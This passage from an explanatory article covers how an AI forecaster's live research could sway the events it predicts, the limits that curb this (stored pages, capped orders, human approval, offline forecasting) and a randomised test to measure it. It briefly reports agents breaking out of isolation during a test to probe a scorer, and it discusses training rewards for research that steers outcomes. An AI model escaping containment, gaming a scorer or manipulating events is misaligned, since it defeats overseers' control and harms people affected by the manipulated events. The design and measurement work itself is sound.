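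Alternatively, a developer can cap the size of real orders. The cap should limit how far an order moves the price, since the same amount of money can move one market much more than another. Under Hanson's rule with b = 1,000, a forecaster can move the price from 50% to 51% by buying 1,000 × ln(0.51 ÷ 0.49), or about 40 contracts, for about $20. If ten copies of the forecaster each buy 40 contracts, the price rises to almost 60%, so the cap has to cover all the copies together.

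On an exchange with an order book, the software would have to calculate the cap from the offers available just before each order. Even a small order could decide a question about whether a market's price will pass a threshold, so the developer should also ban research orders on that market.

### Research first, forecast later

Some systems disconnect the model from the internet before it gives a probability. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test at FutureSearch, with 1,499 questions. An agent researched each question on the live web in October 2025. A model then read the research and gave its forecast in a single step, without searching again.

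Separating research from forecasting lets several models use the same research. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out after the research was complete, so it used GPT-5's findings. It scored 0.134, better than GPT-5's 0.149. A developer who compares five models this way needs one round of live research instead of five.

Separating the research agent from the forecasting model doesn't undo the research's effects on events. If the research agent alarms a bank's depositors by emailing them, disconnecting the forecasting model afterwards won't calm them. Separation does change what training rewards. If the developer trains only the forecasting model, that model can't earn a better score by choosing research that influences events. The incentive returns if the developer also rewards the research agent for the accuracy of the forecasts.

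If the forecasting model can't run searches, it can't check a doubtful point. For example, the supervisor model in Bridgewater's system would no longer be able to send queries to settle disagreements. A compromise is to let the forecasting model search stored pages instead of the live web.

The table compares how the limits affect each kind of research action.

| Limit | Search query | Page request | Message | Market order |
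|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pages | Reaches only the search provider | Blocked | Not covered | Not covered |
| Permitted sites | Returns only listed sites | Allowed on listed sites | Blocks forms on other sites | Blocked on the web unless the exchange is listed |
| Reading requests only | Usually allowed | Allowed | Blocks most web forms, but not a separate email tool | Blocks most orders sent over the web |
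| Tool labels | Usually run without a warning | Usually run without a warning | Can trigger a warning | Can trigger a warning |
| Human approval | Too many to check | Too many to check | Held until a person decides | Held until a person decides |
| Simulated trading | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Never reaches the exchange |
| Capped orders | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Smaller effect on the price |
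| Offline forecasting step | Allowed during research | Allowed during research | Allowed during research | Allowed during research |

A forecaster that uses stored pages and has no tools for sending messages or trading would avoid nearly all the effects in the table. Its research could then affect events only if the search provider published the queries or acted on them.

Any limit can fail if an agent finds a way around it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents weren't forecasting, so the incident is not evidence that AI forecasters try to steer events.

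### A test that a developer could run

A developer could use a randomised experiment to measure how an AI forecaster's research affects events, but no such measurement appears to have been published. The closest study is the Manifold experiment by Rasooly and Rozzi, which measured prices and was too small to detect a modest change in the events.

The developer would randomly assign each of a large set of open questions to live or archived research. The forecaster would use its live tools for live research, but for archived research it would use only stored pages and contact nobody. If live research has no effect on events, about the same share of the forecast events should happen in each group.

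Detecting a smaller effect takes more questions. If half the events in the archive group happen, each group needs about 3.92 ÷ d² questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d at the usual 5% significance level. That is about 1,570 questions per group for a difference of 5 percentage points, and about 39,000 for a difference of 1 point.

The 1,499 questions in the FutureSearch test would be too few for either. With about 750 questions in each group and 29% of the events happening, the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect would be 6 to 7 points. FutureWorld has about 330 usable questions a day, so it would take almost eight months to reach 78,000.

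Most of those questions would be useless for this purpose. Searching for the weather in Dallas, for example, can't change the temperature there. If research affects only one event in 50 and changes its probability by 10 percentage points, the average change is 0.2 points, and the experiment would need almost a million questions per group. The developer should choose questions that research could plausibly affect, such as questions about small web counters or company deadlines, and report the results separately for each kind of action.

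Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Suppose one company has an 80% chance of launching its headset on time, and a forecaster's email raises this to 90%. Another company has a 20% chance, and an email lowers it to 10%. The emails changed both companies' chances, but the average is still 50%.

To detect this, the developer can make a baseline forecast for every question, using only the archive, before assigning the question to a group. If the baseline forecasts' average Brier score differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, live research has probably changed some events. Comparing the final forecasts' scores wouldn't work, because live research would improve them by providing newer information even if it changed no events.

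If the baseline forecast is b and the actual chance of the event is P, the expected Brier score is b² + P(1 − 2b). With baselines of 80% and 20%, the expected score for both headsets is 0.16 without an email and 0.10 after the emails, so the two effects add up instead of cancelling. At these baselines, detecting an average shift of 1 point in the predicted direction would take about 25,000 questions per group.

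The baseline comparison can also miss effects of the research. A baseline of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so its score can't show whether the research changed the event. If emails raise the chance of half the 80% launches and lower the chance of the other half by the same amount, the effects cancel again. The developer could look for such effects by recording, before any research, which way each email is likely to push the event, then testing those predictions.

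The developer would also have to keep the forecasts private during the experiment and avoid trading on them, or the results might include a forecast effect. Questions about the same company should go in the same group, because an email about one product may affect its other products. This reduces the number of independent comparisons, so the experiment would need more questions than the formula gives.

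Searches and page requests are the easiest to test first, because a few extra views of an obscure web page do little harm. Testing messages is riskier. For example, a developer might cause bank runs by emailing the depositors of 1,570 small banks to find out whether such emails cause them.
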